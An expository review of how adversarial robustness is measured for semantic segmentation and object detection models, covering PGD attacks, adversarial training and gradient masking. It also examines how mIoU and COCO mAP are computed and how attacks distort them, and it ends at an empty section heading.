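# Measuring adversarial robustness in segmentation and object detection: mIoU, COCO mAP and the drop under attack

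## Segmentation, object detection and the attacks on them

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, person or sky. An object detector returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Someone who makes small, calculated changes to the pixels can ruin either model's output while the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers have proposed many defences, which they judge by comparing the model's scores on ordinary test images and on attacked versions of them. The usual score for segmentation is mIoU (mean intersection over union), which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. For detection it is mAP (mean average precision), which measures how accurately the boxes are classified and placed.

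*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) describes a segmentation model as a function that returns one number per class for each pixel. The model predicts the class with the largest number, so an image of 500 by 400 pixels receives 200,000 predictions. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes a detector's output as a varying number of objects, each with a box (position, width and height) and a probability for every class, including "background". Detectors first produce many overlapping candidate boxes, and a final step called non-maximum suppression deletes the near-duplicates.

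Developers usually build segmentation and object detection models on a backbone, a feature-extracting network already trained to classify images. The rest of the model depends on those features, so a weakness in the backbone affects every output.

### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an image x in order to make the model's output wrong. Without a limit on δ the exercise would be trivial, since the attacker could paint over the picture. The most common limit is the ℓ∞ budget, written ε: no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to move each red, green or blue value up or down by at most 8 steps. All pixels may change at once. For segmentation, the attacker's problem is

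$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{a} L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where a runs over the pixels, y_a is the true class of pixel a, and the loss L is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacked image must also remain a valid image. Against a detector the attacker can raise the loss for wrong classes, the loss for misplaced boxes, or both. Zhang and Wang found that an attack on either one also damages the other, partly because both outputs rest on the same backbone.

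Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for such a δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient ∇L, computed with the model's parameters θ held fixed, gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted set 𝒮 to the set's edge, and the cycle repeats. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

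Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. But their evidence came from classifiers of small images, where the attack has to change one label. On a segmentation model, as Croce and colleagues point out, the attack has to find one perturbation that changes the predicted labels of 100,000 pixels or more, which is much harder.

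A patch attack limits the area of the image that changes, rather than how much each pixel changes, and attackers often don't try to hide the patch. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, list printed patches and clothing patterns that make a detector miss the person wearing them. A good score under an ℓ∞ budget is not evidence that a model resists patches.

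### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, the assumptions under which a defence is claimed to work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on their own model and applying it to the target. Transfer attacks tend to be weaker. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations on one detector and cut its mAP from 58.70 to 3.61. The same perturbations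 lowered the mAP of a detector with a different backbone only from 69.14 to 66.01. A defence tested only with transferred perturbations can therefore look strong because the perturbations transferred poorly.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker has white-box access to the network and also studies the defence, asks why existing attacks might fail against it, and designs an attack on the whole defended system. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the most important part of any evaluation, and consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks to be of very limited use. An early result from segmentation supports this view. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) found that transforming the input, for instance by rescaling it, made models markedly more robust to perturbations computed without accounting for the transformation, but that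 the gain was marginal once the attack took it into account.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part looks for the perturbation that lowers the current model's performance most, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the perturbed images. Because every training step contains an attack, the method takes a lot of computation. For segmentation, Croce and colleagues cut training time by up to a factor of six by starting from a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier. The defence also tends to lower performance on unmodified images. The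 survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes this trade-off as a central theme in work on detectors.

Other defences only appear to work because they hide useful gradients from the attacker, which is called gradient masking. The damaging perturbations still exist, but PGD no longer finds them. A defence can mask gradients by inserting a step with no usable derivative, by adding randomness, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference and found that seven depended on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was not among the seven, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a perturbation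 budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and a larger budget that doesn't make the attack more successful. Plotting the loss around an image can also reveal masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) includes such a plot for a later classifier defence. The loss surface was full of spikes in which gradient descent gets stuck, and it became much less spiky when the evaluators switched off the defence's random preprocessing.

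### Why classification accuracy does not carry over

The obvious measure of a classifier's robustness is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack, since each prediction is either right or wrong. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains how segmentation and detection differ from classification by counting targets. A classifier has one target per image, a segmentation model has one per pixel, and a detector has one per possible box. The number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels.

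With that many targets an attack can succeed in part. On a segmentation model it may flip a third of the pixels and leave the rest alone. On a detector, Zhang and Wang observed three kinds of error:

- a box stays roughly in place but gets the wrong class;
- the box for a real object disappears;
- a box appears where there is no object.

Winter and colleagues also describe attacks that only shift the boxes, and one that slows the detector down by flooding non-maximum suppression with nonexistent objects. Accuracy scores don't measure this slowdown.

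Reducing these outcomes to a yes-or-no measure would make the result depend on a threshold. If an image counted as broken only once 90% of its pixels were wrong, an attack that reliably flipped 85% of them would score zero. Counting correct pixels avoids the threshold but lets large regions dominate. One of the robust models that Croce and colleagues trained still labelled 71.7% of pixels correctly at a budget of 8/255, while its mIoU, which gives every class equal weight, had fallen from 75.9 to 34.6.

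Researchers have settled on measuring robustness in segmentation and object detection with the task's own metric. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, gives the attack's success rate as the main measure for classifiers, but includes the drops in mAP and mIoU among the measures for detectors and segmentation models. The clean score is the task metric on unmodified test images, and the robust score is the same metric on the same images after a stated attack. The absolute drop is the clean score minus the robust score, in points. Some researchers divide it by the clean score to get a relative drop.

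"The same images" means all the test images. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide for people who test models, distinguishes robust performance, measured on every sample, from "adversarial performance", measured only on samples that the model got right before the attack. Adversarial performance makes sense for a classifier but suits a detector poorly, because a detector rarely gets everything right in a street scene with thirty objects, even before an attack.

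A robust score is an upper bound on performance under the worst possible attack, because the attack used may not find the most damaging perturbation within the budget for each image. The measured drop is therefore a minimum. Zhang and Wang tested one adversarially trained detector, with a clean mAP of 48.0, against two published attacks at a budget of 8/255. Its mAP fell by 3.1 points to 44.9 under RAP, and by 19.5 points to 28.5 under DAG. A paper that had used only RAP could have reported a nearly unbreakable detector. The strongest attack also varies between models. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, re-tested well-known robust segmentation models and found that different models are often vulnerable to different attacks.

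### The first attacks and the first robust detectors

Xie and colleagues introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) in 2017. It was among the first attacks on segmentation or object detection, and two other groups were studying attacks on segmentation at the same time. DAG assigns a random wrong class to every target. At each step, it finds the targets that the model still classifies correctly, computes the change to the image that would lower the score of the right class and raise that of the assigned wrong class, and adds a small multiple of that change. In detectors, perturbing the image also makes the network propose new candidate boxes, which it may classify correctly, so Xie and colleagues attacked about 3,000 candidates per image instead of 300.

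"Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection", which introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), reports its results as drops in mIoU and mAP. One segmentation model fell from an mIoU of 65.49 to 4.09, and one detector from an mAP of 69.14 to 5.92. When the rows and columns of the perturbations were shuffled, the segmentation model scored 65.47, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes and not from their size. The original DAG set no limit on perturbation size, which was only measured afterwards, so these results are hard to compare with later ones.

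Arnab and colleagues introduced fixed perturbation budgets, from 0.25/255 to 32/255, and compared eight segmentation architectures on two datasets. Models with a newer backbone (ResNet) were more robust than the same designs with an older one (VGG), and the model with the best clean score was not the most robust. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, one-step attacks appeared to beat iterative ones at large budgets, and Arnab and colleagues suspected a property of the dataset. Athalye and colleagues soon listed this pattern as a sign that the iterative attack is stuck, so the cause may have been the attack rather than the dataset.

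Zhang and Wang followed in 2019 with adversarially trained detectors, which they called an initial attempt at defence. For each training image they computed two one-step attacks, one on the classes and one on the box positions, and trained on whichever raised the total loss more. Using a single attack on the combined loss, the direct equivalent of adversarial training for classifiers, gave a worse detector on both clean and attacked images. On clean Pascal VOC images, with a box counted as correct at an overlap of at least 0.5, an ordinary detector scored 72.1 mAP and Zhang and Wang's scored 48.0. An attack on the class predictions reduced these scores to 1.5 and 29.1. Their training therefore raised mAP by 27.6 points under that attack but lowered it by 24.1 points on clean images.

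## How mIoU is computed and what an attack does to it

To score a segmentation model, evaluation code compares the predicted class of every pixel with the true class and keeps three counts per class. For "bird", the true positives (TP) are bird pixels that the model labels as bird. The false positives (FP) are other pixels that it labels as bird, and the false negatives (FN) are bird pixels that it labels as something else. The intersection over union of the class is

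$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

IoU is the area where the predicted and the true bird overlap, divided by the area that the two cover together. A perfect prediction has an IoU of 100%, and one that misses the bird entirely has 0%. mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

Pixel accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of all pixels with the right label. A class-by-class version calculates TP / (TP + FN) for each class, such as the share of bird pixels that the model found, and averages the results. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) recounts that PASCAL VOC, an early public competition with 20 object classes, used this average in 2007 and replaced it with mIoU in 2008. The older measure ignored false positives, so it did not penalize models for drawing objects too large.

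An attack changes these counts in pairs. When it makes the model mislabel a pixel, the true class loses a true positive and gains a false negative, and the newly predicted class gains a false positive. The cost depends on the sizes of both classes. Take an image of 1,000 pixels, 900 of road and 100 of person, which a model labels perfectly, and let an attack flip 50 of them. Pixel accuracy falls to 95% whichever pixels they are, but mIoU varies widely:

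| The 50 flipped pixels | Road IoU | Person IoU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, now labelled person | 94.4 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| Person, now labelled road | 94.7 | 50.0 | 72.4 |
| Road, now labelled car | 94.4 | 100 | 97.2, or 64.8 if "car" counts with an IoU of 0 |

The last row depends on a convention, because the image contains no car and the evaluation code needs a rule for a class that appears only in the prediction. The rule is unnecessary if the code first adds up the counts over a whole test set, where every class appears somewhere, but is needed to score each image separately.

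### Summing over the test set or averaging over images

Class-wise mIoU adds up the counts of each class c over all N images, computes one IoU per class, and averages over the C classes:

$$\text{class-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{n} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n}\left(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\right)}.$$

Image-wise mIoU computes the IoUs within each image n, averages them over the set K_n of classes that count in that image, and then averages over the images:

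$$\text{image-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|K_n|}\sum_{c\in K_n}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}.$$

Papers on robust segmentation usually report the class-wise form, often without saying so.

Suppose a test set contains two birds, a large one of 10,000 pixels in one image and a small one of 100 pixels in another. On clean images, the model correctly labels 95% of each bird's pixels, with no false positives. An attack then makes the model miss the small bird entirely but doesn't affect its prediction for the large one. The class-wise IoU for "bird" falls only from 95.0% (9,595/10,100) to 94.1% (9,500/10,100), because it gives every bird pixel the same weight. The image-wise average falls from 95% to 47.5%, because it gives every image of a bird the same weight. If the attack makes the model miss the large bird instead, the class-wise IoU falls to 0.9%, while the image-wise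 average is again 47.5%.

Image-wise averaging doesn't help if both birds are in the same photograph. Their pixels are then counted together, and deleting the small bird again lowers the score by less than one point.

Real datasets contain size differences at least as large as this. Wang and colleagues show a street-scene dataset with one car whose front wheel alone covers about 600,000 pixels, and another car that covers about 1,000. They also report that on clean images, the segmentation architectures DeepLabV3 and UNet have class-wise IoUs of 81.5 and 65.6 for trucks in the Cityscapes street scenes, but score 53.9 and 53.0 if each image counts equally. UNet has trouble with trucks close to the camera, which supply most of the truck pixels, but does about as well as DeepLabV3 on the rest.

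The choice of average only slightly changed the overall ranking of the 15 models that Wang and colleagues trained. But those were ordinary models tested on clean images, and an attack can make the two averages differ much more.

### Large objects kept, small objects lost

Halmosi and colleagues compared the two forms under attack. They tested 22 adversarially trained models and their ordinary counterparts on PASCAL VOC 2012 and Cityscapes. The attack budget was 8/255, and they used the most damaging of ten attacks for each image. Two of the models came from Croce and colleagues. The others were trained with one of three earlier methods: DDC-AT, plain PGD training, or SegPGD-AT, which trains on a version of PGD adapted to segmentation.

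Models trained on half clean and half attacked images scored close to zero on every measure, so the form of mIoU makes no difference for them. It makes a large difference for the models trained only on attacked images, as these results on PASCAL VOC show:

| Model | Class-wise, clean | Class-wise, robust | Image-wise, clean | Image-wise, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, "tiny" | 72.09 | 32.79 | 74.07 | 13.20 |
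| Croce and colleagues, "small" | 73.53 | 32.66 | 75.11 | 12.89 |
| SegPGD-AT, attacked images only | 23.27 | 5.88 | 36.10 | 13.31 |
| PGD-AT, attacked images only | 24.31 | 5.37 | 37.01 | 11.35 |

The tiny model's class-wise robust score is more than five times that of the SegPGD-AT model, but their image-wise robust scores are about the same. The two types of score are much closer to each other on Cityscapes, where a typical image contains most of the classes. The SegPGD-AT model's robust scores there are 20.29 and 22.67.

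Halmosi and colleagues attribute the gap to a size bias. They argue that the models from Croce and colleagues learn to be robust on the largest objects at the expense of small ones. The small model and the SegPGD-AT model have very similar distributions of per-image scores under attack, although their class-wise scores differ greatly, as one would expect if the small model's advantage came from a minority of images with very large objects. In the predictions shown for two photographs of birds, the attacks remove the small birds completely, while more of the large bird remains, especially with the tiny model.

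The evidence for size bias is suggestive but limited. Halmosi and colleagues call it "a possible explanation" when they present the results, but their conclusion states it as a finding. They don't break the scores down by object size, which would test it directly.

One result in their supplement also fits the explanation badly. Used alone on the tiny model, PDPGD, one of the ten attacks, lowers pixel accuracy only from 92.75 to 92.37 and class-wise mIoU from 72.09 to 69.07, but it lowers image-wise mIoU from 74.07 to 20.02.

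PDPGD left 92% of pixels correct but still produced an average IoU of 20%. Lost objects can hardly explain so low a number. According to Wang and colleagues, a PASCAL VOC image contains on average 11.59% of the 21 classes, or about 2.4 classes including the background. Background makes up 74% of all pixels. If an attack deleted every object in every image, the background would still have an IoU of roughly 74%, and the average over 2.4 classes would be about 31%. The 20% average therefore very probably includes zeros for classes that aren't in the images.

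### Classes that are not in the image

Halmosi and colleagues write their image-wise formula as a sum over all classes in every image. If a class is neither present nor predicted in an image, its IoU is 0/0, and they don't state how they handle that case.

As Wang and colleagues explain, a class that is present but missed by the model scores zero, and a class absent from both image and prediction is left out of the average. Definitions differ on a class that the model predicts but the image doesn't contain, like the car in the earlier example. An older definition by Csurka and colleagues gives it a zero, while Wang and colleagues leave it out. For the same PASCAL VOC model on clean images, counting such classes as zero gives a score of 62.30, and leaving them out gives 79.07. On Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset with 65 classes, the scores are 23.95 and 46.23, respectively.

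An attack can widen this difference by changing the labels of only a few pixels. For example, an image might contain two classes, each with an IoU of 90%, and an attack might make the model label a few stray pixels as each of seven absent classes. The image then scores 20% if the absent classes count as zeros, but still about 90% if they are left out. Pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU hardly change. The PDPGD result shows the same pattern, so part of the gap on PASCAL VOC probably comes from stray pixels rather than lost small objects, though the published figures don't show how much. Recomputing the scores without absent classes would separate the two causes.

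Wang and colleagues argue that a few wrongly labelled car pixels shouldn't count as much as missing a real car, and point out that under their rule the stray pixels still lower the score of the class they were taken from. But that penalty can be tiny. If an attack makes the model label 500 pixels of a 100,000-pixel road as a pedestrian, the road's IoU falls by half a percentage point and nothing else in the score changes. An evaluation of attacks that make models detect nonexistent objects needs either the zero rule, perhaps with a minimum size for the false region, or a separate count of false objects.

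When some classes are left out, the order of averaging also matters. Averaging within each image first gives more weight to classes that appear in many images. Averaging each class's IoU over the images that contain it, and then averaging over the classes, gives rare and common classes equal weight. Wang and colleagues recommend this second order for most purposes, but it doesn't provide a single score for each image.

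### Background and void pixels

The order of averaging most affects the background in PASCAL VOC, which is treated as a regular class and covers everything outside the 20 object classes. In class-wise mIoU, background is one of 21 classes and contributes less than 5% of the weight, but when mIoU is computed per image, it contributes half the weight in an image with one object.

"Void" pixels have no class that the evaluation uses. In Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues left them out of training and the attacks' objective. They still let the attacks change the colours of void pixels, which can affect the model's predictions for evaluated pixels.

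Halmosi and colleagues also computed the PASCAL VOC scores without the background, using only pixels that truly belong to an object. The robust scores change as follows:

| Robust score | Tiny, with background | Tiny, without | SegPGD-AT, with background | SegPGD-AT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 71.84 | 52.99 | 46.15 | 9.06 |
| Class-wise mIoU | 32.79 | 43.14 | 5.88 | 4.98 |
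| Image-wise mIoU | 13.20 | 7.31 | 13.31 | 3.59 |

Most of the SegPGD-AT model's 46% accuracy came from background pixels. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that such models essentially learn to predict and protect the background.

The tiny model's class-wise score rises by ten points when the background is left out, even though its accuracy falls. Leaving out background pixels also removes the false positives on them, so a predicted bird that extends into the sky doesn't lower the score. The score without background therefore measures whether the model still recognises the pixels of real objects, but not whether the attack makes it predict objects on the background. An evaluation that reports this score should also report the score with background.

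The image-wise scores without background are harder to interpret. On clean images, the tiny model labels 86.39% of object pixels correctly and has a class-wise mIoU of 79.68, but its image-wise mIoU is only 42.29. Most of these images contain one or two object classes. If the code still counted background as a class with an IoU of zero whenever the model predicted it on part of an object, the score of a one-object image would be halved, which would explain an average this low. This is a guess about the code, since Halmosi and colleagues say they excluded the background's IoU, but the PDPGD result suggests the same zero rule.

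### Which average for which question

Class-wise mIoU is the right choice for comparison with earlier results, since most of them use it. It shows how much of each class's total area survives an attack. But it depends on pixel totals across the whole test set, so when an evaluation picks the worst of several attacks for each image, the attack with the lowest mIoU on that image may not be the one that lowers the class-wise score most. Halmosi and colleagues selected attacks by their mIoU on each image even when computing the class-wise score, so their class-wise robust scores may be looser upper bounds than their image-wise ones.

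Image-wise mIoU is suited to measuring how badly an attacker can damage a particular image. Because it gives each image a score, it also allows a histogram and a significance test. A histogram can show whether a defence loses a little on every image or everything on some, which can differ between two defences with the same mean. An evaluation that uses image-wise mIoU has to state how it treats absent classes and in which order it takes the averages.

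Measuring how well a model segments small objects that share an image with large ones requires a score for each object. These scores need labels that mark each object separately, such as the Cityscapes labels for cars and people. Wang and colleagues count each object's true positives and false negatives exactly and divide the false positives among the objects in proportion to their size. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes splitting the prediction into separate objects and scoring each one. Neither measure was designed to evaluate attacks, but either would test the size-bias explanation far more directly than the gap between two averages does.

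Where the worst outcomes matter most, an evaluator can average only the lowest-scoring images of each class. This works badly if too few images are kept. On PASCAL Context, a dataset related to PASCAL VOC but more densely labelled, all 15 models in Wang and colleagues' study scored 0% on the worst 1% of images without any attack, so an attack could not lower that score. They recommend averaging over several cut-offs, which avoids this problem.

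When an attack alters only one part of the image, it also matters how far the damage spreads. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) measure pixel accuracy separately inside and outside the altered region for 14 models on Cityscapes. A single mIoU over the whole image would combine the damage in the two areas. Under localized attacks, convolutional networks held up better than transformers, whose attention mechanism connects every part of the image to every other. Transformers held up better under localized natural corruptions. Because the measure is pixel accuracy, however, a distant pedestrian outside the region counts for very little.

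Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also found that one attack can't flip every vulnerable pixel at once. They run several attacks in turn on the same region, aim each at the pixels that earlier ones left correct, and count a pixel as wrong if any attack flips it. This finds more of a model's vulnerable pixels than a single attack does. But the resulting accuracy combines results from several perturbed images, so it can be lower than any single perturbation could make it, and it is not a robust score in the usual sense.

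## How COCO mAP is computed and what an attack does to it

Scoring a detector takes more steps than scoring a segmentation model, because the evaluation code must first determine which predicted box, if any, matches each object. It must also account for confidence, because detectors return many doubtful boxes along with the good ones.

The usual rules for computing mAP come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of photographs with labelled objects from 80 classes. Piotr Dollar and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) wrote its evaluation code. The *coco evaluation* module in the detection library Detectron2 runs either this code or a faster version of it.

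### From a list of boxes to one number

For each class, the COCO evaluation code repeats the same procedure at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Here IoU compares a predicted box with a true one.

1. **Sort.** In each image, the code sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and keeps the top 100.
2. **Match.** Starting with the most confident box, it pairs each box with the unmatched object that the box overlaps best, provided their IoU reaches the threshold. A paired box is a true positive and any other box is a false positive. Each object can be matched only once, so a second box on the same object is a false positive however well it fits.
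3. **Rank.** It pools the boxes from all images and sorts them again by confidence.
4. **Draw the curve.** It goes down this list and calculates two numbers after each box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far.
5. **Interpolate.** At each of 101 recall levels (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), it takes the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. Levels that the detector never reaches get zero.

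The mean of the 101 values is the average precision (AP) of class c at threshold t:

$$\text{AP}_{c,t}=\frac{1}{101}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.01,\dots,1\}}\ \max_{r'\ge r}\ p_{c,t}(r'),$$

where p is the precision at a given recall. COCO mAP is the mean over all classes and thresholds:

$$\text{COCO mAP}=\frac{1}{80}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t}\text{AP}_{c,t}.$$

The code ranks the boxes from all images together, so mAP isn't an average of per-image scores, and an attack on one image can change how boxes in another affect the score. Suppose a detector finds one person in each of two photographs, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and reports a false person in a third photograph with confidence 0.6. AP is 1.0. If an attack lowers the second person's confidence to 0.5, the false box ranks above that person's box and AP falls to 0.83, although the detector still finds both people. As with class-wise mIoU,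 keeping the most damaging attack on each image therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest final score.

The average leaves out classes with no true objects in the test set. This rarely matters on the whole dataset, but attacks are slow, so some evaluators use a small subset. If the subset contains no giraffes, an attack can produce many false giraffe detections without lowering mAP.

Detectron2's documentation says the limit of 100 detections applies per image, but Dollar and Lin's code applies it to each class in each image. An attack that produces more than 100 confident false "person" boxes in a photograph can therefore keep the true ones from being scored. The limit also restricts the damage, since the code ignores any further false boxes.

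The code also calculates AP separately for small objects (below 32 × 32 pixels in area), medium ones (up to 96 × 96) and large ones. These scores can show whether an attack mainly affects small objects, but they are harder to interpret when the attack changes the size of the boxes. If an attack shrinks the box around a large pedestrian to a 30 × 30 fragment, the pedestrian counts as missed in AP for large objects, while the fragment is too small to count there. The fragment instead counts as a false positive in AP for small objects, although the attack hasn't affected any small object.

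### False boxes, shifted boxes and lower confidence

Three small examples show how different kinds of damage affect the score. In the first, an image contains two objects of one class. The detector finds both, with boxes that fit perfectly, and an attack adds three false boxes. AP depends on where they rank:

| Order by confidence (T = true, F = false) | Precision up to recall 0.5 | Precision above recall 0.5 | AP |
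|---|---|---|---|
| T T F F F | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| T F F F T | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| F F F T T | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, precision is 1/4 when the detector finds the first object and 2/5 when it finds the second. Interpolation raises the earlier value to 0.4. In the top row, the false boxes do not lower AP because they appear in the list after the detector has found every object. Thirty false boxes in the same position would not lower it either, but a system that acts on every box above a low confidence threshold could still brake for all thirty.

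Suppose an image contains one object and the detector returns one box, with an IoU of 0.82. The box passes the seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, so AP averaged over the ten thresholds is 0.7. An attack shifts the box until its IoU is 0.62. It then passes only 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the average falls to 0.3. AP50, which uses only the 0.50 threshold, stays at 1.0. If the box is the right size and is only displaced sideways, the attack increases the displacement from about 10% of the box's width to about 23%. Once the displacement exceeds a third of the width, the IoU drops below 0.5 and the object counts as missed at every threshold.

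Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which raises the confidence of badly placed candidate boxes so that they replace better ones during non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes near-duplicate boxes.

In the last example, an attack divides every confidence by ten. The order of the boxes stays the same, so every precision and recall value is unchanged, and so is mAP. But deployed detectors usually have a fixed confidence threshold. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a detector discards all boxes below this threshold before non-maximum suppression. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that had a confidence of 0.9 now has 0.09, and the detector reports nothing.

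The measured drop in mAP under this attack depends on the confidence cut-off the evaluator used when saving the boxes. With no cut-off, mAP does not drop, but with the deployed cut-off of 0.5, it falls to zero. Two evaluators could therefore report opposite results for the same detector and attacked images.

### AP50, PASCAL-style AP and COCO mAP

COCO's list of metrics, reproduced in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, calls AP50 the "PASCAL VOC metric" and AP at a threshold of 0.75 the "strict metric". Papers on attacks often use "mAP" for the mean of AP50 over the classes. Winter and colleagues report that this literature generally uses a threshold of 0.5, and they do too.

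PASCAL-style code can also measure the area under the precision-recall curve differently. Cao and colleagues describe AP as the area calculated from the actual steps in recall, without COCO's 101 sampling points. This changes AP only slightly, far less than the choice of IoU threshold does. For the order T F F F T above, the area under the interpolated curve is 0.700 and the COCO value is 0.703.

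Results from radar images illustrate this. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a ship detector with four kinds of patch on 100 test images. Their own patch, AAP, weakens the signal around each ship instead of covering it. They reported AP at 0.50, the mean over the ten COCO thresholds, the share of ships that the detector missed, and the number of false boxes per image:

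| Attack | AP50 | Mean over ten thresholds | Ships missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 69.1 | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4 | 65.8 | 6.5% | 0.052 |
| Robust DPatch | 92.2 | 67.5 | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0 | 48.8 | 30.4% | 0.668 |
| AAP | 37.2 | 16.2 | 41.3% | 1.021 |

A paper could report this detector's clean mAP as 98 or 69, depending on whether it uses AP50 or the ten-threshold mean. Which score falls more depends on the attack. AdvPatch lowers AP50 by 35% of its clean value and the ten-threshold mean by 29%, while AAP lowers them by 62% and 77%. The larger fall in the mean under AAP suggests that many of the boxes that still count as correct at the 0.50 threshold fit their ships less well than before. AP50 alone would miss that damage, so an evaluation should report both scores.

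Robust DPatch lowers the detector's mAP less than DPatch does under both definitions, yet it makes the detector miss more ships and report almost three times as many false boxes. With only 100 images, the two attacks may differ by just a few missed ships. But the result shows that ranking two attacks by mAP can give the opposite order from ranking them by the errors they cause.

### Where mAP overstates the harm

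Cao and colleagues argue that mAP exaggerates the danger of patch attacks on pedestrian detection in driving. In the images they show, a patch splits the box around a person into several overlapping fragments, or leaves one box that covers only part of the body. None of these boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true one, so the evaluation code counts a missed person and one or more false positives, and mAP drops to nearly zero. But the detector still finds at least part of every person in these images, and Cao and colleagues expect that a car would still slow down or stop.

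Their images show that this can happen, but not how much of a typical drop comes from such boxes. Whether a poor box is harmless also depends on how the car uses it. A system that estimates distance from the bottom edge of a box could place a pedestrian too far away if the box ends at the waist. The drop in mAP would then reflect a real danger, though a different one from failing to detect the pedestrian.

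Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, compared mAP with a direct count of vanished objects. They studied backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that a small pattern, called a trigger, later changes its output. This is a different threat from perturbing the input of a normally trained model, but the evaluation faces the same problem. An earlier backdoor, UBA, was supposed to make any object with a trigger disappear, and its inventors had judged it by mAP. Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on COCO images and obtained these results for three detectors:

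| Detector | mAP with triggers | Objects that vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% |

Under UBA, FCOS could still detect more than 70% of the objects with a trigger, even though all three detectors seem to miss almost every object when judged by mAP. Dunnett and colleagues found that the UBA models often returned duplicate boxes and phantom boxes near the objects, probably because UBA trains the model on boxes of zero height and width. These extra boxes lower precision, and therefore mAP, even when the correct box is still there.

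The two columns come from different tests. Dunnett and colleagues measured mAP with a trigger on every object in an image at once, but counted vanished objects with a trigger on one object at a time. Some of the gap may come from the larger number of triggers in the mAP test. The duplicates also come partly from UBA's unusual training, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to ordinary perturbations. But with those perturbations too, an mAP close to zero doesn't establish that objects have disappeared.

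### Where mAP understates the harm

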